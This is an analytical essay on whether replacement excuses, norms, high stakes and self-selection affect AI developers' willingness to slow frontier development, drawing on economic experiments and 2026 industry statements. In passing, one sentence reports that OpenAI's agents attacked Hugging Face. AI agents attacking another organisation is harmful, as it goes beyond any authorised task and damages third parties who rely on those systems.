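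Bradley and colleagues' results only partly fit this suspicion. Observation made more difference when a decision had real consequences than when it was hypothetical, and we would expect the opposite if people merely talked more nicely when watched. But the observers in such studies usually see the decision itself. If that explains the result, an outside evaluator who can read a developer's internal records may do more to change its conduct than press coverage.

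### A norm that may block the excuse

Bartling and Özdemir asked whether a norm against an act stops people from excusing it on the grounds that someone else would do it if they didn't. In a series of experiments, they gave subjects the chance to act selfishly. In some situations, another subject could do so if the first refused. If people use this excuse, they should act selfishly more often in those situations.

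In their 2017 working paper, Bartling and Özdemir reported that subjects were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place, but that they did not use this excuse where a social norm classified the selfish action as immoral. They made a much weaker claim in the 2023 journal article, writing that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

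The weaker wording is easier to defend. The claim that people do not use an excuse implies that its effect is zero, which an experiment can rarely establish. Suppose 40 per cent of people act selfishly when nobody can replace them and 42 per cent when somebody can, with a margin of error of ten points on the difference. These invented figures are compatible with no effect and with a rise of 12 points. It is also hard to prove that a norm explains why an excuse matters in one situation and not in another, because the two situations usually differ in other ways that might explain it.

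The stronger claim still appears in other people's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, cite the 2023 article for the finding that participants do not use the excuse where a norm exists. Anyone who applies the result to AI companies should use the later wording and treat the protective effect of norms as a plausible idea with some support.

Economists often measure social norms with a method from Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. Participants read about an action and rate how socially appropriate it is. They earn money if their rating matches the most common rating among the others, so they have a reason to report what they think the group believes instead of their own opinion. In *Experimental methods*, Charness, Dimant and colleagues compare this method with others, including some that ask people for their own opinions. However, paying participants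 to match may lead them to converge on an answer that stands out for reasons unrelated to the norm.

In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Krupka and Weber used their measure to explain why people share more in some versions of the game than in others. Concern for the norm and for money together predicted these differences, and the relative importance of the two was fairly constant. So people can recognise a norm, care about it, and still break it if they gain enough money by doing so.

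### A norm that people broke

In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, 841 of 1,022 participants rated it socially inappropriate to take one euro instead of donating 1.50 euros for vaccines. Yet most traders in the unrestricted market broke this norm by trying to cancel such donations for a share of only 20 cents.

This seems to contradict Bartling and Özdemir, but both results are possible if norms differ in strength. Suppose a person would gain B from a selfish act and would mind the harm as much as losing H. Someone else would do the same harm in his place with probability r. Breaking the norm costs him a further N, in guilt or in other people's disapproval, whether or not he is replaceable. He acts selfishly when

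B > (1 − r)·H + N

Suppose two people both know the norm and feel it, but N is 12 for the first and 4 for the second. Let B be 10 and H be 8 for both. As r rises from zero to 0.9, the right-hand side falls from 20 to 12.8 for the first person. It stays above B, so he refuses at both values of r, and someone who studied him would conclude that the norm had stopped the excuse from working. For the second person, the right-hand side falls from 12 to 4.8, so he refuses when he is irreplaceable and gives way when he is not.

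On this reading, the vaccine market shows roughly how much the norm was worth to its traders. Few of them would make the same trade when deciding alone. Once replacement was nearly certain, (1 − r)·H was close to zero and most of them tried to trade, so N must have been below 20 cents for the majority. Nearly all of their earlier restraint had come from the belief that they could make a difference. The participants' ratings could not have shown this, because rating an action "inappropriate" doesn't measure how much money someone would give up to avoid it.

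The market's design also kept N low, because traders were anonymous and nobody could blame a particular person afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues describe a study by Riehm and others in which traders could punish one another for immoral trades and often did. An AI company's rivals, staff and customers know its name, which should raise N for its leaders if those people disapprove.

Norms may also differ in what they forbid. Bartling and Özdemir connect their work with the dispute between utilitarian and deontological ethics. A rule such as "never take money meant for the sick" applies no matter how many others would take it, so breaking it counts toward N. A rule such as "do not leave the sick worse off" applies only to someone whose action changes the outcome, so breaking it counts toward H, and counts less as r rises. Two people who both call an act wrong can hold different rules, and replacement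 weakens only the second kind.

### An excuse that changes the norm

Excuses may also weaken social norms. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) tested whether hearing an excuse changes what people think is socially accepted. The study surveyed about 2,400 people, representative of the German population. Each person chose between an ordinary and an organic cotton shirt, between apples from New Zealand and from Germany, and between a flight and a train from Munich to Paris. In each case the cheaper option caused higher emissions.

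For a randomly selected fifth of the participants, one choice had real consequences, though nobody received a shirt or a ticket. A participant who had picked the flight received the price difference of 25 euros, while for one who had picked the train, the researchers paid to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 156 kilograms.

A control group saw only the options. A second group also read some facts, for example that seats were still available and that other people faced the same decision. A third group read these facts and a replacement excuse: "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". A fourth group read the facts and a waste excuse, that the seat might otherwise stay empty. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points, taken from the later and fuller analysis in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann,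 2026).

| What people read | Ordinary shirt (control group 36.3%) | New Zealand apples (22.5%) | Flight (29.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | +4.6 | −0.8 | +3.6 |
| Facts and replacement excuse | +7.2 | +1.9 | +6.7 |
| Facts and waste excuse | +12.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |

The replacement excuse made people more likely to choose the shirt and the flight, but its effect on the apples could easily be due to chance. Its effect was not reliably larger than that of the facts alone. Danzer and Holzmann's comparison may understate the excuse's effect, because a reader who learns that others could buy the shirt can think of the excuse himself. The waste excuse clearly had a larger effect than the facts alone. A developer with thousands of chips idle during a pause could use a version of the waste excuse.

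After choosing, participants rated how appropriate most people would find each option, from −2 to 2. The replacement excuse raised the rating by 0.24 for the ordinary shirt, 0.25 for the New Zealand apples and 0.15 for the flight, but the facts alone raised the flight's rating by 0.16. These shifts are modest, and participants who had just taken the money had a motive to think that doing so was acceptable. Danzer and Holzmann also did not pay for accurate ratings, since payment might have suppressed the self-serving shifts they were looking for. But the groups differed only in what they had read, so the text must have changed the ratings, either directly or by first changing the choices.

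In the formula, this kind of excuse draws attention to r and also lowers N. If N is 10 in the earlier example, the person refuses even when r is 0.9, because the right-hand side is 10.8. If the excuse lowers N to 8, the right-hand side falls to 8.8 and he no longer refuses. Leaders who repeat in public that somebody else would build the technology anyway may weaken a norm that would otherwise have restrained them and their rivals.

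Correcting people's beliefs about one another does not easily repair the damage. Participants had overestimated how many others would choose the three high-emission products, by 11 to 23 percentage points. In a second survey a week or two later, Holzmann and Danzer told half of the returning participants what people had really chosen. This hardly affected their own choices but changed some of their stated intentions. People who had read the replacement excuse were 11.7 points less willing than the control group to drive less, and the correction removed that gap. Intentions were easier to change than choices, which is what we would expect if people adjust their words first. But the comparison between the two is imperfect because no money depended on the choices in the second survey.

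A norm can also protect a competitor rather than the climate. In a separate experiment, Holzmann let participants buy up to two products, each of which earned them two euros and cancelled a donation that would have offset 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Some participants were the only buyer in their market, while others bought first and left the rest to a second buyer. These first buyers bought no more on average than people who were alone, even though the second buyer could take whatever they left. Participants in the shared markets thought it less appropriate to take both products, apparently because the second buyer would get nothing. Second buyers then took much of what was left, so total purchases rose by 0.68 products per market and more donations were cancelled.

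### Is there a norm against racing?

In July 2026 staff of frontier developers and others signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that they asked for preparations that would make it possible to slow development later, not for companies to pause. Dean Ball, a signatory who writes on AI policy, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than that of 2026. Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed because he puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40 per cent, a figure he calls very approximate.

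*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September arguing that companies need to pace the development of their models. Within about an hour, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Nine hours after the essay appeared, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct and said that the details needed work.

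These statements are good evidence for part of a norm. The leaders of four rival developers said the industry should slow down, and each could see that the others had said so. Before that day, leaders could tell themselves that their rivals saw nothing wrong with racing. Participants in the vaccine markets and the German survey overestimated how selfish others were, and executives may have made the same mistake.

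But the statements don't show whether the leaders believed them or were responding to scrutiny. Berkowitz reports that members of Congress were then begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on the threat from AI, 51 days before the midterm elections. He suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen, so even a leader who didn't care about safety had reason to post the same message. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This is better evidence of belief than a post because a company gives something up by delaying a public offering, though it can have other reasons to delay.

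Enforcement is the weakest part. Nobody had settled how slow was slow enough, so a leader could endorse the principle and deny that any particular training run violated it. Some influential people condemned slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who argued that it would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failure to do so would expose their appeal as a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are meant to restrain. He was threatening to punish hypocrisy rather than racing, so a company could avoid the charge either by slowing down or by never promising to.

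Surveys suggest a wide gap between the public and specialists. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed AI development. AI researchers were much more divided when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2023. About a third thought slower progress would be best for humanity, slightly more preferred faster progress, and the rest favoured the existing speed. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, which may have changed many minds. They also measured preferences about speed, not whether people blame companies for racing. Someone can want AI to develop slowly without blaming a company that keeps up with its rivals, and only the blame would discourage its leaders from racing.

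### Stopping alone and slowing together

Whether the replacement argument ("they would do it anyway") is a defence depends on which of two possible norms applies. One is that a developer must stop if its work is too dangerous, whatever its rivals do, which rules the argument out. The other is that developers must slow down together. This norm requires a leader to seek an agreement and keep to it, but until there is one, he can continue at full speed and give the replacement argument as his reason.

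The letter and the September statements mostly support the second norm. Samuel Hammond, an AI policy analyst quoted by thezvi, describes American companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all slowed but none wants to slow alone. He proposes an industry body that could enforce coordinated delays, with narrow exemptions from antitrust law. The exemptions are necessary because antitrust law has its own norm that rivals should not agree to hold back their products.

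Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, comes closest to the first norm. He thinks it is currently irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier developer, and denies that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that if one person or company stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. His argument rests on the consequence that r falls when somebody goes first, rather than on a rule that holds whatever r is. thezvi was not ready to agree but had become much less sure after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause, and reminded them of their earlier commitments to do so. He did not make this conditional on an agreement among them. He also described the staff letter as a call for a "pause button", which goes further than thezvi's account of it, so even the letter's supporters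 disagreed about what it required.

A norm of slowing together could still have a large effect. In the study by Riehm and others, traders preferred to make their own decision depend on whether others traded, and people with that preference will hold back if they expect others to do the same. But being replaceable does not automatically make people want a common rule. Holzmann also had the buyers in his experiment vote on a carbon price. When the revenue went to the state budget, support was about five percentage points lower in the shared markets than among people who bought alone. The difference disappeared when the revenue went back to participants or to climate projects. The experiment involved small sums and ordinary citizens, but it gives some reason not to assume that leaders who feel trapped by their rivals will welcome regulation.

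Krupka and Weber's method could show which norm people in the industry hold. Researchers could ask employees of several developers to rate two companies that keep training a dangerous model, one after its rivals refuse to stop and the other after its rivals have stopped. They could pay employees for matching their colleagues' most common answer. If employees condemned both companies, their norm would not accept the replacement argument as an excuse. If they condemned only the second, the norm would not restrain companies until somebody arranged an agreement to stop.

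An agreement among American companies would not answer the argument about China. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of heart there, and Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He later estimated that the American lead seldom exceeds six to twelve months. But a joint delay of three months would often fit within that lead, so a leader who accepts his argument could not cite China as a reason to refuse one.

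## Very large stakes

Most traders in the vaccine market broke a shared norm for 20 cents or less. A frontier AI company has billions of dollars at stake, but the possible harm is also vastly larger than in the laboratory, and so is the good that the company's leaders hope to do. We therefore can't conclude from the traders' behavior that no norm could hold back such a company.

### Three stakes that grow together

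A decision maker at an AI company has more to gain than one in the laboratory, can do more harm to others, and hopes to do more good. The students in Bonn had only personal gain and harm to consider, because a mouse's death benefited only the person who took the money.

Add G, how much a person values the good, to the earlier formula with his own gain B, the harm H as he minds it and the norm's cost N. If nobody would replace him, he goes ahead when

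B + G > H + N

Multiplying every term by the same number does not change his choice. Suppose B is 10, H is 8, N is 4 and G is zero. He refuses, because 10 is less than 12. If B, H and N all grow a thousandfold, he compares 10,000 with 12,000 and still refuses. But if N stays at 4 while B and H grow a thousandfold, he compares 10,000 with 8,004 and goes ahead. Levitt and List expect money to matter more as stakes rise, which amounts to saying that the moral side grows more slowly than the gain.

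So the ratio matters more than the size, though people also respond separately to their own cost and to the benefit for others. In *Altruism costs*, a Swedish donation experiment, participants were less willing to donate when they had to pay more, and more willing when the charity would receive more in total. The charity's total had less than half as much effect when the money was real as when it was hypothetical, which is a reason to be careful with what people say about great benefits to others.

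Most experiments on stakes raise the gain and the loss together. A player who keeps 100 dollars instead of 10 gains ten times as much, and the other player loses ten times as much. If people decide by the ratio of gain to loss, raising the stakes in these experiments should have little effect. The results would then be weak evidence about a company whose possible gains and harms grow at different rates.

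### Sharing, punishing and lying for more money

Larger stakes have a small effect on how much people share in experiments. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons covering 3,233 people who played for real money. In dictator games, people gave away a slightly smaller share of larger sums, a difference of 0.145 standard deviations. In ultimatum games, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, the difference was only 0.017 standard deviations. A selfish person has a reason to stay fair in that game, because a rejection costs them more when the sum is larger.

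The high stake in the median dictator study was only 20 dollars, about 4.5 times the low one. Studies with a wider gap tended to find a larger effect, and Larney and colleagues estimate from this trend that a hundredfold increase in stakes would produce a difference of 0.44. A large effect, of 0.8, would require more than a thousandfold increase. The evidence for the trend is thin. The only two estimates for a hundredfold increase come from one study in Bangladesh, with 45 people each, and were 1.10 when players gave money and −0.10 when they took it.

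Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked 516 people what share of a lottery prize they would donate to charity if they won. The share fell as the prize rose from 5 to 100 to 1,000 euros, but people still committed about a fifth of the 1,000 euros, which was roughly a month's pay at their age. Nobody gave everything any more, but about as many people as before gave half, so the higher stakes don't seem to have made most people selfish.

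A player who rejects an unfair offer in an ultimatum game gives up money for a principle, and people stop doing this when the amount is large enough. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) had villagers in northeast India divide sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees ($0.41 to $410). There were 916 participants, and the top sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages, according to Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. The experimenters wanted many low offers, so they told proposers that the lowest positive offer was the rational one.

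Proposers offered a smaller share as the sums grew. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, reports that responders rejected more than a quarter of offers when about a month's income was at stake, but only one in 24 when it was about a year's. So few offers were made at the highest stakes that the true rejection rate there could be as high as a fifth. The drop is still striking, because those offers were less fair. If the experimenters had stopped at a month's income, they might have concluded, as several others had, that stakes hardly matter.

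These responders were defending their own fair share, not protecting a third party. The closest parallel in an AI company may be an employee who would have to give up valuable stock to resign in protest. Many people might resign if it meant losing a month's pay, but very few might if it meant losing a fortune.

In lying experiments, the size of the stakes has almost no effect on how much people lie. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 studies with 44,390 subjects. The subjects privately rolled a die, tossed a coin or did something similar, and received more money for reporting a better result, with no risk that an individual liar would be caught. On a scale where 0 is the average for an honest group and 1 means that everyone claims the top payment, the overall average was 0.234, so subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained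 by lying. The most they could gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars. An extra dollar changed the average by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and by 0.003 in comparisons between treatments within a study.

Both numbers are tiny, but we cannot use them to predict what people would do for a fortune. If the trends continued, an increase of 0.003 per dollar would have everyone claiming the top payment once the gain was about 255 dollars higher, while a decrease of 0.005 per dollar would make people completely honest after another 47 dollars. Neither forecast is believable. The experiments show that lying is stable up to 50 dollars, but not what happens above that.

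### Wallets with more money in them

More money can also make people behave better. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 40 countries. The wallets were transparent, so employees could see what was inside. Employees contacted the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those containing the equivalent of 13.45 dollars. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried 94.15 dollars, the rates were 46 per cent for wallets without money, 61 per cent for those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent for those with the larger one.

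Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain this. Security cameras, other people in the room and US state laws on lost property made no meaningful difference to the pattern. But people surveyed said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that the psychological burden of dishonesty rises with the gain and sometimes outweighs the gain. In the formula, N grows with B, and for many employees it grew faster.

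The researchers also left the key out of some wallets. A key is useful to its owner but worthless to the finder, so including one raises the harm of keeping the wallet without raising the gain. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, which is good evidence that people respond to the harm itself.

Most people surveyed did not expect the main result. A group of 299 people predicted, on average, that reporting in the United States would fall from 73 per cent for an empty wallet to 55 per cent for the wallet with the most money, and only 18 per cent of them expected it to rise. A separate group of 279 leading academic economists predicted a slight fall on average, from 69 to 66 per cent, though 29 per cent of them expected a rise. So there is some reason to doubt the intuition that more money must make people behave worse, even when experts share it.

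The results differ between sharing, lying and returning wallets, perhaps because the acts break different rules. Keeping more of a gift is less generous, while keeping a stranger's wallet is theft, and it feels more like theft as the sum grows. No experiment tested this explanation across all three. If it is right, large gains would make AI leaders more careful where they see a decision as clearly wrong, but not where they see it as an ordinary business risk. A training run that may harm someone is not an obvious wrong like theft, and it has no identified victim.

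### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest sum in these experiments was the 1,000-euro lottery prize. Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars when it went public on 19 November 2026, about 80 million times as much. That is nearly eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the lottery prize, and nearly ten more than the ten euros in the Bonn experiment. The Indian experiment had the widest range of stakes in these studies, at three orders of magnitude.

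The 81 billion dollars went to a company rather than one person, and no single safety decision put all of it at risk. A delay like Anthropic's in November presumably costs far less. But even if such a decision involved only a thousandth of the sum, that would still be almost five orders of magnitude more than the lottery prize.

The harm may grow even more, from one patient who misses an operation to about eight billion people, an increase of nearly ten orders of magnitude. Nobody can measure the chance of such a catastrophe, so nobody knows the ratio of gain to harm. Suppose the whole 81 billion dollars depended on a model with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths would be 80 million, with a gain of about 1,000 dollars for each. If the chance were one in a million, the expected deaths would be 8,000, with a gain of about 10 million dollars for each. The ratio differs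 ten-thousandfold between these invented cases because of the assumed chance alone.

### Founders who are already rich

The gap between the stakes in experiments and those founders face may be much smaller if we measure money by what it means to the person receiving it. Economists often assume that people care about the percentage by which their wealth grows. A founder with 10 billion dollars who gains another billion is then only 10 per cent better off. For an Indian villager, a year's income could easily be more than his entire savings. On this measure, the experiment in India tested a larger personal stake than many founders face.

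There is little evidence on how wealth changes the response. Andersen and colleagues let some participants earn money first and found no significant effect, but the average earned was only 493 rupees, about ten dollars. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* describes a game in which Europeans with more than a million euros in the bank divided 100 euros, at most a ten-thousandth of what they had, with someone else. Neither experiment could show how a billionaire would decide with a billion dollars at stake.

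A founder may also want things that more money cannot buy, such as being first, keeping control of his company or deciding how people use the technology. Being rich does not make him want first place any less, and he can lose it to a rival. Someone who has lost interest in money could therefore still have a large B. None of these experiments offered participants anything comparable to first place.

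The mission may matter most. A founder who would never endanger strangers for a billion dollars might do it in the hope of curing cancer, because he would then have moral reasons to do it as well as moral reasons not to. G would be large and B almost irrelevant.

### Harm too large to feel

A possible catastrophe might make a leader far more careful than any student. Falk and colleagues estimated that far fewer people deciding alone would kill eight mice than would kill one, which supports this idea. But that estimate came from a model, and Americans in a later experiment offered about as much for one child as for eight. If concern hardly grows between one victim and eight, it probably does not grow in proportion between a thousand and eight billion. A leader's H would then grow far less than the real harm.

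Nobody can fully feel the good of eight billion better lives, just as nobody can fully feel the harm of eight billion deaths. Of the stakes a leader faces, only his own success is small enough for him to feel fully, so it could influence his decision more than he would think right. He could correct for this by relying on calculations and written rules, which do not have to match his feelings, provided he follows them when they are inconvenient.

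### Large stakes and the replacement excuse

None of these experiments let another person cause the harm if the subject refused. When an employee reported a wallet, for example, nobody else kept the money. The findings about sharing, lying and wallets are therefore evidence about selfishness in general, not about whether people more often use the excuse that someone else would cause the harm anyway when stakes are high. Researchers could test this by repeating the vaccine market experiment with much larger payments and donations.

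The logic of replacement does connect it with stakes, however. If a rival would do the same harm and the same good with probability r, and would stay out if the first company went ahead, a leader goes ahead when

B + (1 − r)·G > (1 − r)·H + N

A high r shrinks both the harm and the good, but not the leader's own gain or the downside of breaking a norm. If r were exactly 1, he would compare only B with N, however much was at stake for the world.

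But r, the chance of replacement, is never exactly 1, and a very large harm remains large when multiplied by the small chance of not being replaced. In the groups with eight mice, someone who treated a 97 per cent chance of replacement as a certainty overlooked an expected loss of just under a quarter of a mouse. With 80 million expected deaths and an r of 0.99, abstaining would still prevent 800,000 of them, so rounding r up to 1 would have far worse consequences, even though the rounding error is smaller.

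A larger harm also raises the r that the argument requires. Consider a leader who minds the harm twice as much as he values his gain, and who has no other motives. He goes ahead if r is above 0.5. If he minds the harm 200 times as much as he values the gain, r has to be above 0.995, and it is hard to see how anyone could know his rivals that well. Large stakes therefore make an honest replacement argument harder to sustain, unless the gain grows in proportion to the harm or the rival would cause more harm.

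Large gains can raise r itself. A market worth billions attracts more companies and gives each more reason to continue, so a leader who predicts that his rivals would go ahead is more likely to be right. He also has a stronger motive to exaggerate that prediction. The lying experiments are mild evidence against this second effect, since people did not lie more for 50 dollars than for a few cents. But those subjects knew what they had rolled, whereas a leader has to estimate r and can choose the estimate that suits him without feeling that he has lied.

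## Self-selected founders and staff

In Bonn the experimenters decided which students would choose alone and which would trade. Dario Amodei and his colleagues, by contrast, chose to work at an AI company, while other people with the same skills chose something else.

Self-selection can shape the industry when people found or join a company, when they stay or leave, and when one company moves faster than the others and sets the pace for all of them. At each point it can favour people who are less bothered by harm, and it can also favour people with particular beliefs, such as that AI is fairly safe or that rivals will never stop. Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of selection, because a leader with few scruples and a leader with an optimistic forecast may approve the same training run.

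### Who takes the job

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether people who care less about morality take the jobs that others consider immoral. In their model, a worker accepts a job when

w − c − θ·m ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c the effort, u the value of the worker's best alternative, m how immoral the job seems, and θ how much this worker minds doing something immoral. We would expect people with a low θ to take jobs that seem immoral, and employers to have to pay more to fill those jobs.

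To measure θ, the experimenters gave people in Zurich a chance to lie for money. Each participant reported a die roll to another person who could not see it. Reporting a higher number earned the participant more, but a lie could cost the other person money and reduce a donation to charity. The experimenters classed those who lied for gain as less scrupulous. The measure is rough, since 28 per cent of participants fell into this group in one experiment and 54 per cent in another, where a lie affected different charities.

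Participants then competed for jobs in markets of six. In the first experiment, with 240 people, the job was to write advice for a client. In some markets the advice was honest and nearly harmless. In others, the worker had to recommend the one option out of ten that paid the client nothing and took away a child's malaria treatment. Almost everyone applied for the honest job. The less scrupulous participants applied for the dishonest job 91 per cent of the time, and the others 62 per cent. The dishonest job also paid roughly 1.50 to 3 francs more per round.

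The second experiment, with 354 people, made every worker replaceable. Each market had four harmful jobs, and a computer filled any that people refused. A worker had to pick a false statement about gun deaths for Americans to read, and move 0.60 francs from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which was very unpopular with the participants. A worker could give up 0.20 francs of pay to move only 0.40 francs instead, which the computer never did. In the counterfactual formula, r was 1 and k could be larger than h, so someone who cared only about the outcome had a reason to take the job and do less damage.

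The more scrupulous participants applied 79 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the less scrupulous, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to get one of the harmful jobs. One participant left the session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the final donations. The experimenters replaced the participant with a research assistant instructed to refuse every harmful job.

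So even a true replacement argument does not persuade everyone to take part. If the people it fails to persuade stay out, those who do the work are more likely to accept the argument or not to need one. This selection was far from complete, since most of the scrupulous participants did apply. Those who stayed out may have done so partly to protect their reputations, because after every round the participants in a market saw photographs of one another and learned who had taken the job.

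Schneider and colleagues also offered some participants a beneficial job, which moved money towards the gun safety charity. Across both kinds of job, scrupulous workers chose the better but more expensive option in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for less scrupulous workers. A scrupulous person who refuses a harmful job may therefore leave it to somebody who does more damage.

In these experiments nearly everyone agreed on which job was immoral. Only about 12 per cent thought it ethical to move money from the gun safety charity to the rifle association. People disagree far more about whether AI work is immoral. Suppose a job at a developer is worth 10 more than the alternative, after subtracting the effort. An engineer with a θ of 1 who rates the work's immorality at 5 takes the job, because 1 × 5 is less than 10. An engineer with a θ of 3 who gives the same rating refuses,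 because 3 × 5 is more than 10. Another with a θ of 3 who rates it at only 2 takes the job, because 3 × 2 is less than 10. The company ends up with both people who care little about doing wrong and people who care a great deal but see little wrong in the work. We cannot estimate from the experiments how many of each there are.

Pay is no better as a guide. In Switzerland, Schneider and colleagues found that wages were 7 to 15 per cent higher in industries that people considered one standard deviation more immoral, after allowing for workers' age, experience and other characteristics. But a high salary at an AI developer may only mean that few people have the necessary skills.

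### Founders and chief executives

In tests with real money, researchers have found little support for the common beliefs that founders love risk and that chief executives are more selfish than other people.

Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship*, compared 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. The entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than the managers did, and the managers as more willing than the employees. Each person then made a series of choices between a 50 per cent chance of 300 euros and a certain sum, which rose from 25 to 250 euros. Here entrepreneurs took about as much risk as managers, and both took more than employees. The three groups disliked unknown odds about equally.

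Entrepreneurs did give losses less weight than managers and employees did. Participants could accept or refuse coin tosses that would either win them six euros or lose them between one and ten. Someone who will risk losing three euros but no more gives losses about twice the weight of gains. Koudstaal and colleagues could not tell whether people who fear losses less are more likely to start companies, or whether running a company makes people fear losses less.

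A founder of an AI company who minds losses less may be more willing to gamble with safety, but may also find a pause easier to accept, because a pause puts the company's lead at risk. The coin toss involved only the participant's own money, so it did not measure anyone's willingness to risk other people's lives. An "entrepreneur" in the main sample was anyone who owned at least 5 per cent of a company they helped to manage and had founded, inherited or taken over. The results held under stricter definitions, but few of these people can have had much in common with the founder of a frontier developer.

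Levitt and List were unsure how to interpret the finding that Costa Rican chief executives were more trusting and trustworthy than students. *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2004) describes the experiment, which had 76 heads of coffee mills and 126 students. Each player started with ten tokens. One player could send tokens to a partner, who received three for every one sent and then decided how many to give back. Fehr and List paid the executives two dollars per token and the students 20 cents, so that the game would matter to both groups.

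In one version, the first player could also threaten to fine the partner four tokens for returning less than requested. Partners returned the most when the first player could have threatened them but chose not to, and the least when they faced the threat. Forty per cent of the executives chose not to make the threat, compared with 20 per cent of the students.

These results count against the idea that business simply selects selfish people. They are less useful for predicting how executives treat outsiders, because the game had no outsiders. Two executives who trust each other may find it easier to agree on a joint pause, but also to keep a bargain that harms a third party, as the buyers and sellers of mice did.

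### People who join because they fear AI

Fear of AI can draw people into the industry as well as keep them out. Drake Thomas works at Anthropic and signed the staff letter on pacing because he feared a catastrophe. We do not know whether that fear also led him to join the company, but developers clearly employ some people who think the technology is extremely dangerous.

Someone with such fears might hope to make AI safer from inside. In the gun experiment, the chance to reduce harm did not attract scrupulous people, who still applied less often. But the people who took the harmful job used that chance fairly often, choosing the less damaging option 17 percentage points more often than workers in the beneficial job chose the more generous one. Higher wages seem to explain part of this gap, and some workers may have wanted to make up for having taken the job. A safety researcher can hope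 to achieve much more than a worker who could reduce the damage by a third, so the experiment may understate how strongly the hope of reducing harm attracts people to AI companies.

People who join for this reason have usually accepted a version of the replacement argument. They think that others will build AI with or without them, and that the result will be better with them. They can be wrong about this without deceiving themselves. Suppose r is 0.7, and people outside the industry estimate it correctly on average, some too high and some too low. With h at 10 and k at 12, a person who wants to reduce harm joins only if she thinks r is above 0.83. Everyone who joins for this reason therefore overestimates r, even though money has influenced nobody's judgement.

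Some leaders made their estimates before they had anything to gain. That counted in the estimates' favour, but it does not protect them against this error, because the belief is what brought those leaders into the industry. People who join may also have thought harder about the industry than those who stay out, and their higher estimates may be right, but their sincerity does not settle whether they are.

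### Who stays

Departures may lead a company to take more risks even if nobody in it changes their mind or becomes less scrupulous. Suppose a company has 50 employees who think its work is too dangerous and 50 who do not. If 20 per cent of the worried employees and 5 per cent of the others leave each year, and the company hires nobody, the worried employees' share of the staff falls from 50 per cent to 37 per cent in three years.

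The job markets in Zurich lasted only 12 or 15 rounds in a single session, but the gap in employment between scrupulous participants and the others did not close with experience. If it changed at all, it grew slightly. In the advice experiment, 21.5 per cent of the scrupulous participants never applied for the dishonest job, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Those who never applied saw others earning high wages after every round.

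Moral erosion could lead to the same decisions. An outsider would have to follow individuals over several years to tell whether a company's worried employees had left or had stopped worrying. The difference matters for prevention, because protecting staff who object might keep worried employees from leaving but would do less for people who have gradually got used to the risk.

Some of those who leave later compete with their old employer, as Amodei did. Their departure may make that employer bolder, but it may also add a new and perhaps more careful company to the industry.

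### Which company sets the pace

Suppose five developers could each release a model that is in fact too dangerous, and each has a 20 per cent chance of going ahead, independently of the others. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Each developer is four times as likely to hold back as to go ahead, yet at least one will probably release the model. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In the vaccine market the least moral traders could set the quantity, but this problem can arise even if all five developers want what is best for the world. They may sometimes misjudge the danger, and the one that goes ahead will tend to be the one that has underestimated it most.

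If one developer abstains, the chance r that at least one of the other four goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. A leader who says that somebody else would probably do it can therefore be right, even when every company usually holds back.

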